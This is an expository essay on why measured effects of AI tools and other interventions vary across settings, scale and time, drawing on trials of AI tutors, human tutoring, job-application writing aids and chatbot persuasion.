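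A later trial makes some of the simpler explanations less likely. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. The tools ranged from coaching chatbots that asked Socratic questions to simulated business people whom students had to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tools either immediately or a term later. Across 7,200 students in 55 classes, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages (0.02 to 0.51). So adding AI to a university course doesn't always lower performance, even when nobody supervises students while they use it.

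Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier, negative studies to the freedom they gave instructors. That is plausible, but their trial doesn't test it, because no class received a tool designed by someone else. The Maryland instructors also had some freedom, since they could choose the materials and how the assistant replied. The two studies also covered different subjects, and Li and colleagues measured results on proctored exams, while the Maryland study measured course grades. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little statistical power to tell which designs worked best, or where.

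Some contradictions come from how researchers compared people. Liu also studied a mathematics tutor called Goblins among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Barshay reports that those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. But pupils' use of Goblins wasn't randomly assigned, so the contrast with Maryland could reflect selection bias rather than a better tutor.

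Researchers can learn more by changing one feature within a single study. *Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) describes an evaluation of educational software in Gujarat by Linden (2008). Pupils did worse when the software replaced time with a teacher and did better when they used it outside school hours. This supports displacement better than the survey answers in Maryland do, because the software was the same both times. It still doesn't show how much of the difference came from the software and how much from the extra hours.

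A feature can also help in one study and hinder in another. Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of a tutor in Turkish schools and found that restricting its answers protected students' learning. But Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, found that a different restriction reduced learning. They randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor available only after a period of independent reading, or a textbook with unlimited use of the tutor. The students with unlimited use scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. Perhaps restricting a tutor to hints helps but making students wait for it doesn't, or perhaps university students can manage without either restriction. Either way, it is too broad to conclude that guardrails improve learning.

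### What to expect in the next setting

A head teacher choosing an AI tutor wants to know what effect it would have in their school. For a new setting like this, the prediction interval gives a range that should contain the true effect, by convention with 95% probability, if the setting resembles the ones already studied.

Suppose the average effect is 0.06 SD, as in the 141 large school trials, and that true effects in different settings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. This second number is an assumption chosen for illustration. If researchers knew both numbers exactly, the prediction interval would be

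0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or from −0.14 to 0.26 SD

An effect of zero is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 standard deviations below the average, and about 27% of a bell curve is below that point. So the average effect within a setting would be harmful in roughly a quarter of new settings, even though the product helps overall. It would be a loss of more than 0.10 SD in about one in 18 settings and a gain of more than 0.10 SD in about one in three. These fractions count settings, so they don't give the share of people who would be harmed or helped.

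| Spread of true effects between settings (SD) | Prediction interval (SD) | Settings with harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.16 | 12% |
| 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.26 | 27% |
| 0.20 | −0.33 to 0.45 | 38% |

A confidence interval around the average can hide this variation. Twenty trials as precise as the average one in England and the United States would give a confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.115 SD, and a newspaper could fairly report that the product works. Five hundred such trials would narrow the interval to between 0.05 and 0.07 SD. The prediction interval would hardly change, because more trials make the estimate of the average more precise but don't reduce the differences between schools.

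Researchers have to estimate the true spread by removing the part of the observed spread that comes from chance. With the same imprecise trials, a true spread of 0.10 SD would produce results with a spread of about 0.13, and a true effect that was identical everywhere would still produce a spread of about 0.08. Two trials with different results don't prove that the effect depends on context, and a handful of trials give only a rough idea of how much it does. In Maier and colleagues' review, the results for programming students did vary more than chance would explain, so a prediction interval for the next course would be even wider than the confidence interval around the average.

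### Why subgroup findings often disappear

If an assistant helps in some places and harms in others, the natural next step is to look for the kind of person it helps. Researchers use the term "moderator" for a characteristic that an effect varies with. Trial reports include many moderators, but many of them don't reappear in later trials.

The most common mistake is to test the effect in each subgroup separately. If an assistant raises everyone's score by exactly 0.20 SD, a trial with 390 people per group has 80% power to detect the effect. But if half the participants are women, testing each sex separately halves the data, and the trial has only about 51% power to detect the effect among women, and the same among men. About half of such trials (2 × 0.51 × 0.49) would find a significant effect for one sex and not the other. They would appear to show that the assistant works only for women,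 or only for men, when it works equally well for both.

Testing the difference between the two effects avoids this mistake, but that difference is hard to measure. Each subgroup contains half the people, so its estimated effect is √2 times as uncertain as the overall effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the uncertainty by √2 again, which makes the difference twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between the effects on women and men therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.10 SD, or about 6,300 per group instead of 1,570. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes about 25,000 per group.

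Researchers can also check many characteristics and notice only the striking results. If none of ten independent characteristics matters, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In Maryland, the estimated loss among students whose parents had not been to university was more than twice that of other students. Liu and colleagues highlight this in their abstract, although they describe the evidence for differences between groups as generally limited.

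A difference between subgroups may also have a cause other than the trait that defines them. In the Nigerian trial, the gain was 0.42 SD larger for girls than for boys, a statistically significant difference. But one of the nine schools admitted only girls, and its students had been doing worse than the others before the programme began. De Simone and colleagues warn that this school appears to have influenced the result. The programme may have suited girls, or it may have suited that school, so a ministry that used this result to target girls could direct the programme to the wrong children.

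De Simone and colleagues also found that students with better earlier results gained more. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, found signs of the same pattern among 318 university students learning Python or game theory, some of whom had access to a GPT model. Students who attempted a problem before asking for help, or who checked the answers, later did better in an exam without AI than those who copied. Well-prepared students were more likely to attempt problems first or check answers, which would explain why they benefit more.

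Two very different studies agree, which makes the pattern more believable. But students chose for themselves whether to think first or copy, so selection bias may explain some of the difference in marks. Allowing for behaviour reduced the link between prior knowledge and exam scores by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python, which leaves most of the link unexplained. A trial that randomly required some students to attempt each problem first would be a much better test.

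### Choosing the sites and the questions in advance

Prediction intervals are reliable only if the next setting resembles those already studied, and the earliest sites are often unusual. The economist Hunt Allcott showed this in 2015 using an American programme that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme had 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101, and his predictions were substantially too high. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas tended to sign up first, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save.

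This is site selection bias, and random assignment within each site doesn't prevent it. In the example where effects average 0.06 SD with a spread of 0.10 SD across settings, suppose the first trials all took place in the better half of settings. Their average would be about 0.14 SD, more than twice the true average, and further trials in similar settings would make researchers more confident in the inflated figure.

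AI trials can have the same bias. The Nigerian researchers needed schools with computer labs and students willing to stay late. The volunteers had scored slightly higher than other students in one term's exams and slightly lower in the next, which suggests that they were of similar ability but doesn't show whether their schools were typical. Li and colleagues relied on instructors willing to build AI tools for their own courses, who may well get better results than instructors told to build them by a dean.

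The statistician Elizabeth Tipton has developed methods for choosing study sites that represent the population a decision is about. For a school programme, researchers list all the schools that might receive it, group them by characteristics likely to change its effect, such as size and past results, and recruit from each group in proportion to its share of the list. If one kind of school refuses to take part, the researchers at least know which schools they have no evidence about.

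The National Study of Learning Mindsets used this approach. It tested an online exercise, lasting less than an hour, that taught American pupils of about 14 that people can develop their intellectual abilities. About 12,000 pupils took part, in 65 schools from a random sample of the country's public high schools. The researchers registered in advance which pupils and schools they expected to benefit most. As they predicted, the exercise raised the grades of lower-achieving pupils, by an average of 0.10 points on a four-point scale. The gain was larger in schools where classmates thought well of taking on challenges.

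Naming the moderators in advance stops researchers from picking the most striking of many comparisons. It doesn't show that a moderator causes the difference in effects, since schools where pupils welcome challenges may also have better teachers. It also doesn't reduce the number of sites a study needs. Suppose researchers predict that the effect of AI tutors is 0.10 SD larger where a teacher is present. If half the sites have a teacher present and effects otherwise vary between sites by 0.10 SD, they would need about 50 trials, each as precise as the average large school trial, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those school trials typically had about 2,400 pupils, so testing this one prediction would take roughly 120,000 pupils.

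## Why do effects change when a tool goes from a trial to everyone?

Even a trial in typical schools can be a poor guide to a national launch, because a programme and the people who use it often change as it grows. Education researchers have documented this best for human tutoring, which American schools expanded rapidly after the pandemic, partly because earlier trials had found large effects.

*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials of tutoring by people. The *Review of Educational Research* published the study in June 2026. In the 2024 working paper, the average effect was 0.42 SD, seven times the average in the 141 large school trials. But 59% of the tutoring trials tested programmes for fewer than 100 pupils, where the average effect was 0.55 SD. The average effect fell to 0.32 SD in programmes for 100 to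 399 pupils, 0.25 SD for 400 to 999, and 0.14 SD for 1,000 or more.

American school districts mostly want to know how a large tutoring programme would affect standardised test scores. For American programmes measured by those tests, the effect was 0.21 SD with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD with 1,000 or more. The second figure is very imprecise, because only nine of the 265 trials tested programmes that large. Yet about three-quarters of American state-school pupils live in districts that would need a programme of at least 1,000 pupils to tutor 28% of their pupils, the average share in districts that offer intensive tutoring.

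A newer trial suggests that even 0.16 SD was too high. In the 2023–24 school year, researchers randomly assigned 9,000 students across the United States to tutoring and compared them with 11,000 who received none, according to The Hechinger Report. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) reports gains of 0.06 to 0.09 SD.

### Where the effect goes

Kraft and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline. Two of them imply that the early figures were too high and the effect itself didn't shrink.

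One of these is selective reporting, though Kraft and colleagues call the evidence for it mixed. If researchers had left disappointing small trials unpublished, the published ones would include many results far above the average and few far below it, and suspiciously many that only just reached statistical significance. Kraft and colleagues found neither pattern. But trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, against 0.22 SD for those published elsewhere, and the gap was wider among programmes for 1,000 or more students (0.33 against 0.09). This could be because journals are more likely to publish favourable results, or because the unreviewed trials are more recent and recent trials have smaller effects anyway.

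Narrow samples can also inflate an effect size. Suppose tutoring adds 4 points to a pupil's reading score. If scores in the whole year group have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, the effect is 0.20 SD. But if a small programme takes only weak readers, whose scores have an SD of 12, the same 4 points become 0.33 SD. In 89% of the studies, the programme targeted low-performing pupils. Small programmes probably choose their pupils more narrowly than large ones. If so, part of the decline in effect size comes from dividing by a larger SD rather than from pupils gaining fewer points.

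In the other explanations, the effect really does shrink. The easiest of these to check is that large programmes have a weaker design. Programmes for more than 400 pupils were about 10 percentage points less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring than those for fewer than 100. Programmes for more than 1,000 planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours in programmes for 100 to 399. Adjusting for differences like these weakened the link between size and effect by about 30%. Design may account for less than that, because the calculation also adjusted for the type of test, the country and the decade.

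Tutoring programmes that keep a strong design seem to lose less of their effect as they grow. Kraft and colleagues looked at programmes that met in person at least three times a week during school hours, with no more than three pupils per tutor, a set curriculum and at least 15 hours in total. Among these, the effect was 18% smaller with 100 to 399 pupils than with fewer than 100, compared with 42% smaller among all programmes. The gap was narrower with 400 to 999 pupils, where the effect was 44% smaller among programmes with these features and 54% smaller among all programmes. Only one of the largest programmes had all these features.

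The pupils change as well. Those in the smaller programmes were 13 percentage points more likely to be learning English as an additional language and 8 points more likely to come from low-income families. Some studies have found that tutoring helps struggling and poorer pupils most, so a programme that starts with them and then expands will add pupils who gain less. The evidence shows that the mix of pupils differs, but not how much of the decline this explains.

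Finally, large programmes may deliver less than planned. Most of the trials didn't measure this, but reports from American districts since the pandemic describe missing tutors, crowded timetables and pupils who didn't turn up. The University of Chicago Education Lab (2025), which helped run the trial of 20,000 students, found that tutoring worked in many forms and places but that students were getting far less of it than they needed. Kraft and colleagues question whether a programme works if it becomes harder to deliver properly as it grows, though supporters tend to say that the programme works and schools failed to deliver it properly.

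### The same contract from a charity and a government

Small and large programmes are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. A trial in Kenya avoided this problem by randomly choosing who ran the programme. Earlier trials, mostly run by charities, had found that hiring extra teachers on short, renewable contracts raised pupils' scores, presumably because teachers who might lose their jobs have a reason to work hard. Kenya's government planned to hire such teachers nationwide.

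*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in 192 state schools, divided at random into three equal groups. One group got no extra teacher. Each school in the other two got money to hire one on an identical contract, with the charity World Vision managing the programme in one group and the Ministry of Education in the other. After 17 months, pupils in the group managed by the charity scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in the group with no extra teacher. In the group managed by the ministry, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

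Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them and succeeded in September 2011. Bold and colleagues suggest that contract teachers employed by the government stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance, even though the union's demands didn't formally cover the teachers in the trial. The ministry also paid salaries later and made fewer monitoring visits, and pupils learned less where salaries were late. The teachers' measured characteristics explained little of the gap.

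The contrast between the two groups is less certain than it sounds. Before adjustment, the gains were 0.15 SD under the charity and 0.12 SD under the ministry. The large gap appears only after adjusting for starting scores, which happened to be higher in the ministry's schools. The adjustment is reasonable, because Bold and colleagues checked the random draw and found no problem. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 SD has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.35. The national programme also sent about one teacher for every two comparison schools, so the trial may understate what contract teachers achieved under either manager.

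The ministry and the charity each managed 64 schools, so the number of schools can't explain the gap between their results. If the gap is real, it comes from the ministry's administration and the politics of a national programme, neither of which a charity's pilot would have revealed.

Expanding a program can also cause a shortage of something that a trial needs only a little of. In the 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee found that young children learned more in smaller classes. In 1996, California began paying schools to cut classes in the early grades from around 30 pupils to 20, so schools had to hire thousands of extra teachers at short notice. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin later found that the smaller classes raised achievement, but that hiring so many teachers with neither experience nor full certification offset part of the gain, particularly in schools with many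 poor pupils.

### Software can be copied, but its users can't

Expanding an AI tutor would not have caused a shortage like California's, because the millionth copy of a program is as good as the first and no pupil has to have an inexperienced tutor. A company may still weaken the design as it expands, for instance by switching free users to a cheaper model or limiting how much they can use it. Selective reporting and narrow samples also distort the results of software trials, as they do in tutoring trials.

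The larger risk is that people use the software differently outside the trial. Suppose an AI tutor raises the scores of pupils who use it regularly by 0.30 SD and does nothing for the rest. In a trial with volunteers and a teacher in the room, 80% of pupils might use it regularly, so offering it would raise the average score by 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 SD. If a ministry then gave every pupil a login and only 15% used it regularly, the average gain would be 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 SD, less than a fifth as large, even though the software was the same.

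The 0.30 SD effect may also rise or fall because expansion changes the mix of users. Pupils who use an AI tutor on their own initiative are probably keener than average, and they might have studied just as hard without it. But a trial that recruits keen volunteers could miss the pupils with the most to gain.

One estimated effect that grew comes from Freadom, an Indian reading app that offers children short illustrated stories in English. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which the company replaced stories chosen by editors with personalised recommendations in one section of the app, for a random selection of users. Over two weeks, use of that section rose by 60% and use of the whole app by 14%.

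The company then introduced the recommendations more widely, but only for users who met an eligibility threshold. In *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect over five months using regression discontinuity, which here means comparing users just above the threshold with users just below it, who should otherwise be much alike. For users who began receiving recommendations during this period, the estimates were 2.5 times as large as in the trial of 7,750 students. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that, for algorithms, the effect found in a trial may be the minimum to expect when the tool is used widely.

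One app is limited evidence for that conclusion. The trial included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, and a comparison around a threshold describes only the users near it, so the two estimates may be for different kinds of children. The trial's estimate of a 60% increase was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 93%. Most of the benefit came in a user's first weeks, apparently because children then ran out of stories that suited them.

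The outcome was also use of the app, with 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting one and 0.3 for clicking to see its description. The 2022 paper didn't measure learning, so it doesn't show whether the children's English improved, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that they can't tell what the children would otherwise have done with the time. The Freadom results are still good evidence that the effects of software don't have to shrink when a company releases it widely.

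### When everyone has the same advantage

A pupil's score depends mostly on the pupil's own tutor or app, but a job applicant's success also depends on what the other applicants are using. An effect of one person's AI use on someone else is called a spillover. Because of spillovers, a tool can have a completely different effect when everyone uses it than when one person does.

Imagine 100 equally good applicants who all apply for the same 100 jobs, which are filled one after another. Each job goes to one applicant, and anyone can win more than once. Without AI, each applicant wins one job on average. Now suppose an application written with AI is 1.5 times as likely to win as one written without it.

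| Applicants with AI | Jobs won by each applicant with AI | Jobs won by each applicant without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | | |

A trial that gave AI to a random half of the applicants would find that they won 0.40 more jobs each, on average, than the other half. That is a good reason for any single applicant to use AI. But if all of them used it, they would not each win 0.40 more jobs, because there would still be only 100 jobs. Half of the difference in the trial comes from the users winning more jobs, and half from the comparison group winning fewer as a result.

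The potential outcomes from the start need a second ingredient to describe this. Let Y(1, *s*) be the average outcome for people with the assistant when a share *s* of everyone has it, and Y(0, *s*) the average for people without it. Then:

what the trial measures = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

what a launch to everyone does = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

In the example, when *s* is one half, the first is 0.40 and the second is zero. The two are equal if nobody's outcome depends on what other people use, which is the assumption behind ordinary trials.

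The problem is familiar on social media. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) describe an experiment that boosted some of the people who post on a platform. Those people then spent more time there than the comparison group. But the difference doesn't show what would happen if the platform boosted everyone, since the posts would presumably compete for the same readers.

Spillovers can also help people. If pupils with an AI tutor explain things to classmates without one, the comparison group improves too, so the trial understates how useful the tutor is.

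### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The applicants in the table were equally good, so it made no difference who got the jobs. Real applicants vary, and employers have long used written applications to tell them apart. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how this can work even if the writing is of no use to the employer. If a good application takes less effort for able workers, they will send better ones, and employers can treat a good application as a sign of ability. Employers can no longer judge ability this way once everyone can produce a good application without effort.

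Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran a trial with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour platform. Those randomly given algorithmic help with writing their CVs were 8% more likely to be hired. This is evidence that an individual applicant gains from such help, but as in the table, the comparison can't show what happens when everyone has it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the whole market for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade how well each proposal was tailored to the job, for example whether it showed that the worker had read the description and understood the task.

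Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

After ChatGPT's release, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones took less effort. The average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half.

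Over the same years, though, more workers joined the platform, job descriptions became longer, and AI may have changed which coding tasks people outsourced. A comparison of the market before and after ChatGPT can't separate these changes from the loss of the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a mathematical model of how workers choose their price and effort and how employers choose between workers. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals.

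In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, employers can tell little about workers' ability, since visible characteristics such as ratings explain only about 3% of the variation in it. They rely more on price instead, which hurts able workers because they tend to charge more.

Employers' overall benefit hardly changes (it rises by less than 1%) because the lower ability of the workers they hire is roughly offset by wages that are 5% lower. Workers as a group end up 4% worse off, even after counting the time they save on proposals. A trial that measured only employers' satisfaction could therefore miss most of what had happened.

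The 19% and 14% come from a simulation of an extreme case, in which employers learn nothing from written proposals and have nothing to replace them. Real employers can interview people or set a small paid task before hiring. Help with writing also may not always destroy information. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that employers were less satisfied with workers who had received help, and suggest that clearer writing makes ability easier to see. Correcting the language of a CV may well do this, while generating a whole proposal is more likely to hide who wrote it. Galdin and Silbert's data are strong evidence that written proposals became a weaker signal on this platform, but weaker evidence of how much worse hiring became.

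Some collective effects don't require competition. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser randomly gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more similar to one another than those written without AI. Each writer may be glad of the help, but people who read many of the stories get less variety. Doshi and Hauser could detect this even though they randomised individuals, because they compared the stories within each group as well as scoring each one.

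### Randomising whole communities

Researchers can capture many spillovers by giving the assistant to whole, randomly chosen groups of people who affect one another, such as schools or firms. A school's results will then include whatever pupils pass on to their classmates, and a firm's will include the time employees spend reading one another's AI-written reports.

Comparing whole groups gives the total effect but doesn't show how much of it is spillover. To measure the spillover, researchers can also vary the share of people in each group who get the programme. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this in France with a scheme that helped young graduates find work. In each of 235 areas, they randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then chose the individuals at random. They could then compare jobseekers who weren't offered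 help in an area where half were with jobseekers in an area where nobody was. In the notation above, this gives Y(0, 0.5) − Y(0, 0), the spillover.

After eight months, jobseekers who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same areas. Part of this gain came from jobs that those others would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce. The scheme's overall benefit was very small, although an ordinary trial would have made it look successful.

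The drawback is the number of communities needed. When groups are very large, the sample-size formulas given earlier reduce to 15.7 × ρ/d² groups on each side, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups and *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD). If ρ is 0.05, researchers would need about 79 towns with the assistant and 79 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, however many people live in each town, and they would have to keep AI out of the second 79.

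Spillovers can also cross the boundaries between randomised groups. The Kenyan trial randomised whole schools, but the union's campaign was national. Freelancer.com workers from all over the world compete in a single market, so randomising towns would be useless there. The platform could instead randomise categories of work, for example by allowing its AI writing tool for website design but not for data entry. This would capture competition within each category, but it would miss workers who moved between categories, and it couldn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT.

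## How long must people be followed?

The size of an effect, Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) in the notation used earlier, can vary with the time *t* at which researchers measure it. A trial that tests people only once, at the end of a programme, measures the effect only at that time. Education researchers have followed a few groups of children for much longer, in one case into adulthood, and the later results have often contradicted the early ones.

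### When later results contradict early ones

The most common change is fade-out, the shrinking of an effect after the intervention ends. Emma Hart, Drew Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills in Children and Adolescents*, pooled 86 randomised trials with 56,662 participants. All the trials had measured children at the end of a programme and again later. The researchers estimated how well the first effect predicted the later one, using a straight line:

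later effect = a + b × effect at the end

The slope *b* was lower after one to two years than after six to twelve months, so less of the initial effect carried over. The constant *a* was small but positive, which means that programmes had some later effect that the first test hadn't picked up. With invented values of 0.03 for *a* and 0.40 for *b*, an initial effect of 0.50 standard deviations (SD) would shrink by 54%, to 0.23 SD, while an initial effect of 0.10 SD would shrink by 30%, to 0.07 SD. Hart and colleagues did find that larger effects faded more. Chance probably explains some of this, because it tends to inflate the largest initial estimates.

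Effects can fade even if nobody forgets what they learned. Suppose tutored pupils can solve 62 problems out of 100 at the end of a programme and the comparison group can solve 56. A year later, after everyone has had the same lessons, the scores are 75 and 74. The gap has closed because the comparison group caught up. Forgetting could also close it, and readers who see only the gap can't tell which happened. The difference matters for decisions because a student who learns to program a term early can use the skill for that extra term, even if everyone else learns it later.

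An effect can also reverse. Tennessee offered free pre-kindergarten places to four-year-olds from low-income families, and assigned them by lottery where too many families applied. Children who got a place were ahead on early reading and number tests at the end of the year, but the lead was gone a year later. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 of the applicants through state records in *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade* (2022). From third grade onwards, children who had got a place scored lower on state tests than applicants who had not, and the gap was largest in sixth grade, at about age 12. The children who had got a place also had more disciplinary incidents. The early tests covered only children whose parents had consented, so the early lead is less certain than the later deficit.

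Nobody has established why this happened. One possibility is that pre-kindergarten taught letters and numbers that the other children soon learned anyway, while it displaced something with slower benefits, such as play or time with an attentive adult. A quick gain combined with a slow loss can produce such a reversal. If a programme brings a gain of 0.30 SD that halves every year and a loss that grows by 0.05 SD a year, the total effect is 0.30 SD when the programme ends, 0.10 after one year, −0.03 after two and −0.11 after three. People who worry about AI and learning have a similar pattern in mind, in which learners get quick answers but are eventually worse off for the practice they missed.

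Effects sometimes reappear after they seem to have gone. Project STAR, the Tennessee class-size experiment of the 1980s, randomly assigned 11,571 pupils to classes between kindergarten and third grade. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues, 2011) matched 95% of them to tax records and measured the quality of each pupil's class by their classmates' scores at the end of the school year. Pupils randomly placed in better classes scored higher at first. Most of that advantage had faded by eighth grade, but at 27 they were earning more. Pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, compared with an average of about 26%, although the data were too imprecise to show whether class size affected earnings.

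Chetty and colleagues suggest that good early classes taught habits such as effort and initiative, which employers pay for but later exams barely measure. Teachers still rated students from those classes higher on these habits in fourth and eighth grade. The ratings are consistent with the students' higher earnings but don't prove that the habits caused them, because nobody randomised the habits separately from everything else about the class. A researcher who had stopped at the eighth-grade tests would have concluded that the benefit was over.

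Other effects arrive late because an organisation has to learn how to use something. John Pane, Beth Ann Griffin and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, tested a course that combined a textbook with software that chose problems for each pupil. They randomly selected which of 147 American schools got it. The course produced no gain in the first year, but in the second it raised high-school pupils' scores by about 0.20 SD. The estimate for middle schools was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out zero. Teachers may have needed a year to fit the software into their lessons. The second year's results came from new pupils, so the researchers would have missed the improvement if they had followed the first year's pupils instead of the schools. An employer who judges an AI assistant after its first month may likewise be measuring mostly how staff perform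 while they are still learning to use it.

### How quickly AI persuasion fades

Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have gone back months later to people who talked to an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models argued for positions on British policy in chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants were 12.9 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale than people who had chatted about something neutral. Five to 10 months later, the difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the models' large advantage over professional fundraisers was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

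A one-month follow-up would have predicted these figures poorly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, 12.9 points would fall to about 0.1 after five months (12.9 × 0.4⁵), considerably less than the later study found. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of an opinion change disappears quickly and a small part lasts.

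*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no decline. The effect of a chatbot that argued about moral questions was slightly larger two weeks later than straight after the conversation. The study had only about 50 participants, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

How long people use an AI system is separate from how long researchers follow them afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly aimed at changing their minds. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard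 deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

These results show how much a conversation arranged by researchers differs from ordinary use. They don't show that persuasion weakens with longer exposure, because the covert chatbot could argue only after users raised the topic, and may have had few chances to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The 21 points would presumably fade as well. If they shrank in the same proportion as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 3 points would remain.

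The 1-point estimate is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, a comparison of two of them would have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's starting opinions lowers that threshold, but even if those opinions accounted for three-quarters of the variation, it would be 0.06 SD, nearly twice the estimated effect. The trial is good evidence against a large effect of covert persuasion over eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether the true effect is zero or 2 points, or about what several years of such persuasion would do.

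### Advice, mood and loneliness

In a British trial of personal advice, the result depended on when it was measured. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) had 2,302 adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, and 60% of the hobby group said they had followed suggestions from their conversations.

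Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a well-being measure that combined ten questionnaires (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). A study that ended on the first day would have reported a small harm, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. About 95% of participants came back, so dropout probably doesn't explain the change.

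People who followed the advice did feel better at the follow-up than people who ignored it. But the same was true in the hobby group, and those who acted on advice may have been more ready to change their lives. The trial also couldn't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one, because every participant talked to one. It tested only a single conversation, whereas the cases that worry people most involve months of heavy use.

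Some trials have run longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and detected no significant effects on loneliness or dependence. A year-long trial tested Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infant health. Norell and colleagues recruited 400 people who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and randomly assigned half to Rosie and half to a monthly children's book club, according to *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026).

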